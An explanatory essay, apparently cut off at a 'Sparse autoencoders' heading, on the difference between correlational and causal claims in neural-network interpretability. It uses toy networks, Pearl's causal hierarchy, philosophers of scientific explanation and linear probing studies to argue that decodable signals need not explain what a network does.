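# Correlation and causation in the interpretation of neural networks

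## Signals inside a neural network and claims about them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers choose the network's general layout, and a training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down how the finished network does its job. Interpretability is the study of how it does so, and much of the work involves looking inside the network for numbers that rise and fall with something a person recognises, such as the sentiment of a film review or the presence of a dog in a picture.

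A number inside a neural network that correlates with some property may help produce the network's output, or it may only vary with other numbers that do. If nobody has shown that the number affects what the network does, the question is whether the correlation counts as an interpretation of the network at all.

Epidemiologists rely on correlations because they cannot make people smoke, but researchers can experiment on neural networks without such limits. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists things researchers can do with artificial networks but mostly cannot do with brains: record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, read the strength of every connection, and switch any neuron off or force it to a chosen value. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls neural networks "closed, deterministic systems that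 we designed and built ourselves" and thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things.

Olah considers separating correlation from causation one of the hardest problems in interpreting neural networks. A neuron that responds to pictures of dog heads might detect the head, an ear, fur parting in a certain way, or something that tends to appear near dogs. Nobody has a complete list of the functions it might perform, so an experiment that distinguishes between two or three candidates may leave out the right one.

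Recording neurons' activity also takes less work than experimenting on them. A layer of 100 neurons contains 2^100 possible groups of neurons, about 10^30, which is too many to test. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) say that correlational methods became popular in the 2010s partly because networks had outgrown the older practice of reading rules directly off the weights, and researchers wanted something fast.

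### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers and computes a new list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as a(0) and the list at layer l as a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)), so the last list is the output. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. The network computes new activations for each input, using weights that stay fixed after training. A single entry in a layer's list is usually called a neuron.

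A list of n activations is also a point in n-dimensional space, and researchers often look for directions in that space instead of single neurons. To read a direction v, one multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient and adds the results: v1a1 + v2a2 + … + vnan. With two neurons, the direction (1, 0) gives the first neuron's activation and the direction (1, 1) gives the sum of both activations. Directions are useful because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the properties that people recognise often don't correspond to individual neurons. "Signal" here means either a neuron or a direction.

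How well a signal predicts anything depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often. The training distribution supplies the examples used in training, and the test distribution supplies the inputs used later to check the network or a claim about it. When the two distributions differ systematically, the new inputs are out-of-distribution.

A correlational claim is that a signal varies with a concept or a behaviour, and observation alone can establish it. A causal claim is that changing the signal would change what the network does. The usual evidence for a causal claim is an intervention, in which researchers change an activation during a run and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. Olah's dog-head problem concerns what makes a neuron respond. How that response affects later computation is a separate causal question, and a neuron can have a clear trigger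 but no effect on it.

People blur these differences when they call a signal "interpretable", a word they use in at least three senses. They may mean that a person can label the signal ("this neuron responds to dogs"), that it predicts behaviour, such as whether a chatbot will refuse a request, or that it shows how the behaviour comes about. Joshi and colleagues draw a related distinction between explanations that serve a purpose such as prediction and explanations that describe the structure that actually produces the behaviour. They think interpretability researchers often implicitly claim the second kind of explanation when their evidence supports the first.

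### A toy network

A small network can satisfy the first two senses and fail the third. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. Its one internal layer has two neurons, h1 and h2, which copy x1 and x2 respectively. The output y copies h1, because the connection from h1 to y has weight 1 and the connection from h2 to y has weight 0.

In the training data, each input is 1 half of the time, and the two inputs agree in 90% of cases. For example, x1 could represent whether a request is abusive, x2 whether it mentions a particular demographic group, and y whether the system refuses. Mueller and colleagues use nearly the same two possibilities to explain why the causes of a refusal matter: a system that responds to abuse should generalize to new situations far better than one that responds to a superficial feature that often accompanies abuse.

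| x1, x2 | Share of training data | Share if inputs are independent | h1, h2 | Output y | Output with h2 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 45% | 25% | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 5% | 25% | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 5% | 25% | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 45% | 25% | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the training data, h2 and y match in the top and bottom rows, which together make up 90% of cases. The output is 1 in 90% of cases where h2 is 1 and in 10% of cases where h2 is 0. A probe (a small classifier that predicts something from activations) would therefore predict y with 90% accuracy from h2 alone. But if an experimenter sets h2 by hand, the output does not change in any row, whatever value h2 takes.

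Next, suppose we run the network on data in which the two inputs are independent. Its weights have not changed and h2 still copies x2, but h2 now matches y in only 25% + 25% = 50% of cases, the same as chance. If the inputs agreed in only 10% of cases, a prediction from h2 would be wrong in 90% of cases.

So h2 has an accurate label, "x2 is on", and predicts the output well on the training distribution, but it has no effect on the output. Intervening on h1 completely determines the output.

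No path leads from h2 to y, so the 90% comes from a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. Here the confounder is outside the network, in whatever process makes x1 and x2 agree. That process sets x2, which sets h2, and it also sets x1, which sets h1 and then y. The confounder is easy to overlook when one considers only the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) avoids this by treating the network and its input distribution as one structural causal model, which is a diagram of which variable affects which, with an equation for each variable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets up a small network in the same way, with the input as the only source of randomness.

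In the toy example, the missing causal path is easy to see because the connection from h2 has a weight of zero. Large networks seldom have such an obvious gap. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that interventions on individual neurons reveal causal links to all the neurons downstream, and so only reproduce the network's architecture. That architecture is fully known but rules out very few causal links, so we still have to find out whether a given signal affects a given behaviour, and by how much.

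### Pearl's three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns what one learns by observing, and is typically written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, and is written P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that the experimenter sets x instead of waiting for it to occur. Counterfactuals concern how a past case would have gone if something had been different. For example, if someone took an aspirin and their headache stopped, would it have stopped without the aspirin?

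Under Pearl's rule, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap between seeing and doing with an observer who learns only the sum and difference of two dice. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If somebody simply writes down "2" as the sum, whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at 1 in 6. The toy network has the same structure.

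A correlation can also suggest the opposite of the true causal effect. In another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, and that resistance keeps them alive.

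A second small network, the correcting network, shows why more observations of the same kind cannot establish whether h2 affects the output. It has the same inputs and the same h2, but it replaces h1 with a neuron h3 that is 1 when the inputs disagree. Its output is h2, reversed whenever h3 is 1. For all four possible inputs, this output equals x1. Both networks therefore produce the same output and the same h2 value on every input, so no one can distinguish them from recordings of x1, x2, h2 and y, however many there are. Yet in the correcting network, reversing h2 alone would reverse the output on every run.

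| Level | Question about h2, on the training distribution | Toy network | Correcting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | When h2 happens to be 1, how often is the output 1? | 90% | 90% |
| Intervention | If someone sets h2 to 1 on every input, how often is the output 1? | 50% | 90% |
| Counterfactual | On a run where h2 and the output were both 1, would the output still have been 1 with h2 at 0? | Yes | No |

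Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this. The three levels stay distinct for almost every structural causal model (a model drawn at random has probability zero of being an exception), and data from a lower level cannot answer some questions at a higher level. They add that causal inference from observations is still possible, but it requires something besides the observations, usually an assumption about which variables affect which.

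This also works in the toy network. When a common cause z has been measured, Pearl's formula averages P(y | x, z) over the values of z, weighted by how often each occurs. Here z is x1. The output is never 1 when x1 is 0 and always 1 when x1 is 1, and each value of x1 occurs half the time, so the formula gives P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 1)) = 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 50%. This is correct and required no intervention. The correcting network produces the same recordings, so the formula gives 50% again, but the true value is 90%. The assumed diagram is correct for the first network and wrong for the second, which can't be determined from the recordings because they are identical.

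The average effect of an intervention can hide counterfactual effects on individual runs. When the correcting network runs on independent inputs, the output is 1 half the time whether h2 is set to 1 or to 0 throughout. Yet flipping h2 flips the output on every individual run, so anyone who reported only the averages would wrongly conclude that h2 has no effect on the output.

This problem is hard to avoid with people, because nobody can give a patient the drug and then rerun the same week without it. An experimenter can repeat a network's run with one number changed because, as Asiaee notes, the activations and output are deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts a more general objection to the distinction between the upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals. The philosopher Tim Maudlin held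 that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Pearl replied that the levels still differ technically, because questions about interventions may need only the knowledge of which variables affect which, without the exact form of the laws that connect them.

Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims in interpretability as claims about interventions, phrased as counterfactuals. This is more cautious than one might expect, given that networks can be rerun. Their view and the view that reruns can answer counterfactual questions both seem tenable, depending on what the claim is about. For a claim about a specific activation and replacement value, rerunning the network gives the answer. For a claim about a concept such as honesty or refusal, researchers must first decide which activations represent the concept and what to hold fixed while changing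 them, and rerunning the network can't settle those choices.

For example, if activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse, the evidence supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, meaning that a probe can recover it, but not that the layer computes refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the layer has a causal influence under the tested conditions, but there may be other routes to refusal, and the effect may not extend to new kinds of prompt.

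### How "mechanistic" interpretability got its name

At first, the word "mechanistic" roughly marked research that reaches the causal levels. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of articles on image-recognition networks that began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits, the connected groups of components that carry out a behaviour, from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. Saliency methods dominated interpretability in computer vision at the time, but scepticism about them was growing. A definition from 2021 compared the new work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code.

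The term "mechanistic interpretability" later took on broader meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The narrow technical use requires causal mechanisms and excludes work that only correlates activations with inputs and outputs. The broad technical use covers any study of a network's internals. The other two uses are cultural and refer to either the work of a particular research community or interpretability research as a whole. For example, sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned "features", are commonly called mechanistic interpretability, although Mueller and colleagues class them as correlational.

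A study's label is therefore a poor guide to its level of evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among the field's failure modes claims that don't match what was measured, such as offering decodability as proof of computation. In a pilot audit, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of the published claims they examined could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to restore a strict meaning of "mechanistic interpretability". It reserves the term for explanations of the network itself that are falsifiable and causal-mechanistic. It takes the idea of a causal-mechanistic explanation, one that covers the process from end to end, from the philosophy of science.

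## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what separates an explanation from an accurate description. They mostly agree that claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a bird guidebook, which describes a species correctly without explaining why the species develops or behaves as it does.

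The claim that h2 matches the toy network's output in 90% of training cases is testable, because a count of 60% would refute it. It is not causal, and a causal version of it would be false. Whether the match explains the output is a separate question. People often treat testable, causal and explanatory claims as the same, but a claim can be one of these without being another. For example, someone might say that a chatbot refuses requests because of a hidden tendency to refuse exactly the requests it refuses. This sounds causal, but no observation could count against it.

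### Derivation from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the circumstances in which it happened. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the relevant laws and circumstances could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened.

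They set four conditions. The description of the event being explained must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable at least in principle, and they must be true. A claim can therefore be testable and true but still not be an explanation, because it lacks the law or the derivation.

A 90% correlation does not let us strictly deduce the output, but Hempel later accepted statistical explanations whose premises make the event highly probable. Whether h2 qualifies depends on whether "the output is 1 in 90% of cases where h2 is 1" counts as a law. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". The second, even if true, does not explain why any member is bald. The h2 correlation looks much more like the second, since it depends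 on which inputs someone happened to collect and falls to 50% when the inputs are independent. However, Hempel never found a satisfactory general test for distinguishing laws from accidental generalizations.

Hempel and Oppenheim did see some use in weaker findings. They wrote that if a critic traces an artist's peculiarities to a neurosis, this may at best indicate a positive correlation and a direction for further research. A correlation inside a network would likewise be a lead to investigate.

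Their account also seems too permissive for neural networks. We can derive any network's output exactly from its weights and input, so if its equations count as laws, every output already has an explanation. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner accept that one could describe a language model completely as one enormous mathematical function, but they think this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

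The best-known objection to Hempel is that his conditions ignore the direction of explanation. If a flagpole has height h and the sun is at angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. We can use the same law of optics to derive the height from the shadow, h = s × tan θ. Both derivations meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow does not explain the height. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, attributes the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

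In the toy network, we can also reason backwards, deducing from the weights and an output of 1 that h1 and x1 were both 1, but the output does not explain the input. A probe also reasons backwards when it recovers a property of the input from a later layer. The layer's activations may help to explain what the network does next, but they don't explain why the input had that property.

A valid deduction from a true generalization can also fail to explain its conclusion because a premise is irrelevant. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills fails to become pregnant, so one can validly deduce that a particular man who takes them will not become pregnant, but the pills make no difference. In the toy network, the output is 1 whenever h1 and h2 are both 1. This rule holds on all data, so one can validly deduce the output of any run where both neurons are 1, even though h2 contributes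 nothing to it.

### Statistical relevance and screening off

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, concluded that Hempel was wrong to look for high probability. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but they also do so without it. Likewise, if a chatbot refuses 95% of the requests in some dataset, a signal that has nothing to do with refusal will accompany a refusal 95% of the time.

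Salmon asked instead whether a factor changes the probability of an outcome. Within a class of cases A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B when P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A). The probability of B may be low even when C is present. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, and most of them never do. Salmon still held that the syphilis explains the paresis, because it makes paresis more likely than it is in the general population.

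By this test h2 is relevant to the output, since the probability of an output of 1 is 50% over the training data and 90% when h2 is 1. But a sudden drop in a barometer's reading passes the same test, because a storm is much more likely after one, and the drop doesn't cause the storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure across the region causes both.

To deal with such cases, Salmon borrowed the idea of screening off from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A property D screens off C from B, within A, when

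P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C).

Once we know that pressure has fallen across the region, we learn nothing more about the storm from the barometer reading. But if we know only the reading, learning the regional pressure still helps, because the barometer may be faulty. The regional pressure therefore screens off the reading, and by Salmon's rule a property that has been screened off loses its explanatory value.

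For the toy network, let A be the training data, B an output of 1, C the condition h2 = 1 and D the condition h1 = 1.

| What we know about the run | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| Only that it comes from the training data | 50% |
| h2 = 1 | 90% |
| h1 = 1 | 100% |
| h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 | 100% |

The probability is 100% given h1 alone and stays there when h2 is added, whereas h2 alone gives 90%, so h1 screens off h2. Adding h1 to h2 raises the probability to 100%, so h2 does not screen off h1. Salmon's rule therefore correctly keeps h1 and discards h2, and applying it requires only recordings.

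However, the rule works here only because somebody recorded h1. If they had recorded only h2 and the output, nothing in the data would have screened off h2. Salmon accepted this consequence. He thought that "symptomatic" explanations have genuine explanatory value as long as nobody knows that they cite mere symptoms, and that causal explanations, once available, replace them.

Exact copies are harder to deal with because they give the same probabilities. Since h1 always equals x1, neither screens off the other. The same would be true of a third neuron that copied x1 but had no connection to the output. This is a practical problem as well as a logical one, because neural networks often compute much the same information in several places.

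Screening off can also rule out a real cause. The correcting network produces the same recordings of x1, x2, h2 and y, so x1 screens off h2 there too. Yet flipping h2 in that network flips the output on every run.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more general reason why statistical relevance can't show what causes what. Suppose B causes both A and C. Under the usual assumptions, the pattern of statistical relevance is the same as if A caused B and B caused C. Shalizi, in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, traces the difficulty to Salmon's notation, which does not distinguish P(Y | X = x) from P(Y | do(X = x)). Salmon did understand the difference, and appealed to possible experiments.

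Salmon grouped together the values of a variable that give the outcome the same probability when observed. Shalizi describes a repair by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, which groups values that give the outcome the same probability when someone sets them. In the toy network, h2 = 0 and h2 = 1 are in different groups under Salmon's version but in the same group under the repaired one. In the correcting network, they are in different groups under both.

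By the time he wrote *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) no longer believed that a collection of statistically relevant factors gives a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon. Salmon thought they were right to believe that they didn't understand the tides, because they didn't know how the moon affected them.

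On his later view, a correlation itself needs an explanation: either one of the correlated things affects the other, or they have a common cause. The confounder in the data explains the correlation between h2 and the output, but this explanation includes almost nothing about the network.

Salmon distinguished real causal processes from others by whether they carry a mark. A car that scrapes its fender on a wall keeps the scrape, while a shadow that bends as it crosses the wall straightens again on the other side. In the toy network, a change to h1 reaches the output and a change to h2 does not. Recordings alone can't show this, because someone has to make the changes to see their effects.

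### Interventions and mechanisms

Millière and Buckner summarize the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism as the view that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while all other variables stay fixed. On this view, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different, and it doesn't need to include a general law.

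Interventionism can distinguish the copies that screening off could not. Changing h1 changes the output, but changing x1 while holding h1 fixed does not, so x1 affects the output only through h1. Changing an unconnected copy has no effect. Interventionism also gives the right answer for the correcting network, where changing h2 while holding h3 fixed flips the output.

The condition about keeping other variables fixed matters because without it, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that h2 does nothing. If the experimenter flips x2 in the correcting network and lets everything else respond, both h2 and h3 flip, their effects cancel, and the output stays the same.

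For an interventionist, then, the h2 correlation in the toy network doesn't explain the output, because we can't infer from it how the output would change if we changed h2.

Biologists who know that one thing affects another often still want to know how. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing across the gap and binding. The organization includes the spacing of the cells, which are close enough together for diffusion to work.

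Machamer and colleagues represent a mechanism as A → B → C, where each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. They consider statistical relevance useful for describing mechanisms but insufficient, because it leaves out what the parts do. For example, they attribute the disappearance of pneumonia to what penicillin does rather than to penicillin itself.

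The toy network has a complete mechanism of this kind for h1, which copies x1 and is multiplied by 1 in the output. The neuron h2 receives x2 but has no effect on the output. Millière and Buckner illustrate a similar limit of probes with the example of someone throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represented the word.

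An intervention can also show that part of a network has an effect without showing what that part does. Suppose a chatbot refuses fewer requests after researchers replace the activations in one of its layers. This is good evidence that the layer affects refusals, but the layer could be detecting danger, detecting rude wording or supplying something that every answer needs. An interventionist can count this result as a modest explanation, whereas a mechanist would consider it an incomplete sketch of a mechanism.

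We know the arithmetic behind every connection in a network, so in one sense no causal link is ever missing. Links can go missing when we try to explain what the arithmetic accomplishes in fewer, more familiar terms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires such an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, "the output equals x1" is true of both small networks, but "h1 passes x1 to the output" describes the steps of only the toy network.

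Machamer and colleagues limited their analysis of mechanisms to neurobiology and molecular biology, though they suspected that it applied to many other sciences. They did not claim that all explanations describe mechanisms. I think their analysis suits neural networks better than its original scope might suggest, because networks have definite parts that act in a definite order.

### Whether science needs to explain anything

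Some philosophers and scientists have rejected the demand for an explanation. The statistician Karl Pearson wrote in 1911, "Nobody believes now that science explains anything". He regarded science as a kind of shorthand description. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that a physical theory should summarize and classify experimental laws, and that explaining them by the underlying nature of things belonged to metaphysics. This is close to instrumentalism, the view that a theory need only predict observations, not describe what produces them. Realists hold that successful theories describe, at least roughly, what produces the observations.

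Bas van Fraassen reads theories as literal descriptions of the world, but thinks that a scientist who accepts one is committed only to its being right about what people can observe. For him, explanation is a practical matter of answering a "why" question that somebody asks in a particular context. In his variation on the flagpole example, a man builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will reach a certain spot. If someone asks why the tower is so tall, the shadow is part of a good answer.

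The training of neural networks offers a parallel. If someone asks why the output was 1 on a particular run, the answer is h1. If they ask why the connection from h1 has a weight of 1, the answer may well be that training rewarded outputs that matched x1. So the output can help explain the network if the question is about how training shaped the weights. Causation still runs forwards, from the training examples to the weights, just as the builder's intention came before the tower.

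Salmon's case against instrumentalism rests on the agreement between two ways of finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. Physicists can estimate it by watching smoke particles jitter or calculate it from the electric charge needed to deposit silver from a solution, and the results agree. If molecules and ions did not exist, he argued, this would be as miraculous as if California's grape harvest and Brazil's coffee harvest contained the same number of grapes and beans every year.

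A realist about the concepts inside a network could look for similar agreement between methods that have little in common. Two probes that find the same direction in the same recordings offer weak support, because a confounder in the data would bias both. Agreement between a probe and an intervention offers stronger support.

The instrumentalist position is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. For someone who only wants to predict when the toy network will output 1 on inputs from the training distribution, h2 is right 90% of the time, and its lack of causal influence doesn't matter. Researchers also don't have to speculate about activations as nineteenth-century physicists did about atoms, because they can read every activation exactly. But *A Mathematical Philosophy* compares a network's "features" with subatomic particles, which researchers must posit before they can find, so the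 old dispute may return about features.

Interventions still matter to an instrumentalist, because their results are also observations. The toy and correcting networks give different results when someone flips h2, so a theory that fits the recordings but wrongly predicts the result of this experiment fails by the instrumentalist's own standard. To ignore interventions, an instrumentalist must also decide that only predictions about undisturbed runs matter. That choice is sensible for some purposes, but it needs a separate justification.

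### Explanations without causes

Other philosophers think that science must explain but deny that every explanation is causal. Hempel allowed explanations to use non-causal laws such as the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and quantity of a gas without implying which of them changes the others. Salmon thought this too permissive. After someone has inflated an air mattress, we can use the law to deduce from the resulting pressure, volume and temperature how much air they blew in, but those later values don't explain why they blew in that amount.

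Mathematical explanations are a better case for the non-causal side. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. Tracing every movement of her hands would not show that no sequence of movements could have succeeded.

Some facts about neural networks have explanations like this. Consider a single neuron that reads x1 and x2 directly and outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. No training procedure can make it detect when the inputs disagree, as h3 does in the correcting network. The neuron outputs 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. It outputs 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) only if b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w1, w2 and b satisfy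 both sums.

Geometry explains another limitation. A layer of 100 neurons can have at most 100 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If the layer represents 101 properties, each with its own direction, at least two of the directions will not be at right angles, and increasing the signal for one of those properties will change the reading for the other. This happens regardless of how the network learned the directions.

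An interventionist can reply that these explanations still show what would happen if things were different. With an extra layer of neurons, the network could detect disagreement, and with 101 neurons, all the directions could be at right angles. This seems right, and it blurs the boundary between causal and non-causal explanation. Even so, the algebra explains why every attempt to train the single neuron fails, and no experiment on one trained neuron could establish that.

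So an explanation of a neural network need not be causal, but this does little to make the h2 correlation an explanation. The algebra and geometry hold for every choice of weights and data. The agreement between h2 and the output is not mathematically necessary, and it can disappear with a different collection of inputs.

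## What probes and feature labels measure

The toy network has only two internal neurons, so anyone can check both against the output. A layer of a large language model has thousands, and any weighted combination of them might correlate with a concept. Researchers therefore usually use a second, smaller program to search. If they have labelled examples of the concept, they can train a probe. Without labels, they can train a sparse autoencoder and then work out what its features respond to.

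### Building a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model distinguishes past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. They run several thousand sentences through the model and record the layer's activations, a, for each one. They label each sentence c = 1 if it is in the past tense and c = 0 if it is not. Then they look for a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, to use in the formula

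p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w · a reads the layer along one direction, with the weights as coefficients. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the sentence is in the past tense. A computer adjusts w and b to minimise the average, over all the sentences, of

−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)],

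which is near zero when the probe gives the correct label a probability near 1. Most researchers also add a penalty for large weights. The language model's own weights stay as they were. Finally, the researcher counts how often the probe is right on held-out sentences, which played no part in the fitting.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio helped establish probing in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate probe to each layer of image-recognition networks and found that the probes were generally more accurate at later layers.

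A probe's high score shows that some weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts the label with that accuracy on inputs like the held-out ones. This accuracy is the probe's estimand, the quantity it estimates. A probe does not estimate how the network's output would change if someone altered the decoded concept, which is the estimand Joshi and colleagues contrast with the probe's.

The probe's weights don't show which neurons matter to the network either. Suppose someone fits a probe to predict the toy network's output from h1 and h2, using least squares with a penalty of 0.05 × (w1² + w2²). On the training data, the best weights are 0.7 for h1 and 0.2 for h2. This probe classifies every case correctly, but more than a fifth of its weight is on h2, which has no effect on the network's output. The penalty causes this, because it is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated neurons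 than when it is all on one.

### Why decodability is about access

It is tempting to say that a successful probe has found information in the network. But the information was in the input already. Let X be the input, C a concept and A the activations, and let I(C; A) be the mutual information between C and A, which measures how many bits someone learns about C, on average, by seeing A. The network computes A from X alone, so A can depend on C only through X. The data-processing inequality then gives

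I(C; A) ≤ I(C; X).

In the toy network, for example, the concept could be x1. The input determines x1 completely, so it carries 1 bit of information about x1. The neuron h2 matches x1 in 90% of training cases, so it carries about 0.53 bits. No later calculation on h2 can recover the missing 0.47 bits.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that if a network gives different sentences different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Asking whether such a network "contains" information about grammar therefore reveals nothing about the network, since a file storing the sentences in a reversible code would contain the same information.

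Probe scores still differ between layers because a linear probe can use only some of the information. Suppose a layer of the correcting network holds copies of x1 and x2, and the concept is whether they disagree. The copies fully determine whether they disagree, but a linear probe applies a cutoff to a single weighted sum, which cannot detect disagreement. On independent inputs, it therefore gets at most three of the four input combinations right, or 75%. A linear probe that reads h3, which is 1 when the inputs disagree, gets 100%. Computing h3 adds no information but makes some of it easier for a linear probe to use.

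On the original training data, the same probe on the plain copies would score 95%, because the one combination it gets wrong can be one that makes up only 5% of cases. Answering "they agree" every time would score 90%. So a score near 100% may mean little until somebody compares it with the score from always giving the most common answer.

Easy access to information matters to a network because a neuron in the next layer, like a linear probe, starts by computing a weighted sum. It could therefore pick up in one step whatever the probe can decode. Whether any later neuron does so depends on its weights, which don't affect the probe's score.

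### Control tasks and unused properties

A more powerful probe can extract information that a linear one can't, but it may learn the task itself instead of showing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training contained no information about these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

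| Probe | ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| With one hidden layer | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With one hidden layer | Second | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improves its accuracy on real parts of speech but makes it far better at memorising arbitrary tags. Probe accuracy suggests that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech slightly better than its second, but selectivity, the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on arbitrary ones, is higher for the second. The probe may do well on the first layer partly because individual words are easier to identify there.

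Pimentel and colleagues objected to restricting probes in this way. They argued that the best probe for estimating how much information the activations contain about a property is the most accurate one, however complicated. They are right, but that estimate is less interesting because, by the data-processing inequality, the activations can't contain more information about the property than the input does. There is good reason to restrict the probe when measuring how easily accessible the information is, though the result then depends on the restriction.

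Researchers still follow the idea behind control tasks, but they seldom report selectivity. Most use linear probes and compare them with simple baselines, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels. Some also try the probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that probes and sparse autoencoders can give plausible results even on such networks.

Even when selectivity shows that a probe did not simply memorise its answers, the network may not need the information the probe found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) tested this with networks trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In some of the training sets, every example had the same value for a grammatical property such as tense, so the property could not help the network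 choose the answer. Probes could still recover the property from the trained networks.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, ready-made lists of numbers that represented each word at the start. The training task did not require the networks to learn tense or to remove it. In artificial tasks, the probes even recovered properties that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise, with accuracy well above chance. Similarly, a probe can read x2 perfectly from the toy network's h2, although the output never depends on h2.

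Researchers now widely accept this limit, and careful studies call a probed property "decodable" rather than "used". Joshi and colleagues nevertheless report that practitioners often find a direction that a probe reads accurately, then fail to change behaviour reliably by pushing the activations along it.

### Sparse autoencoders

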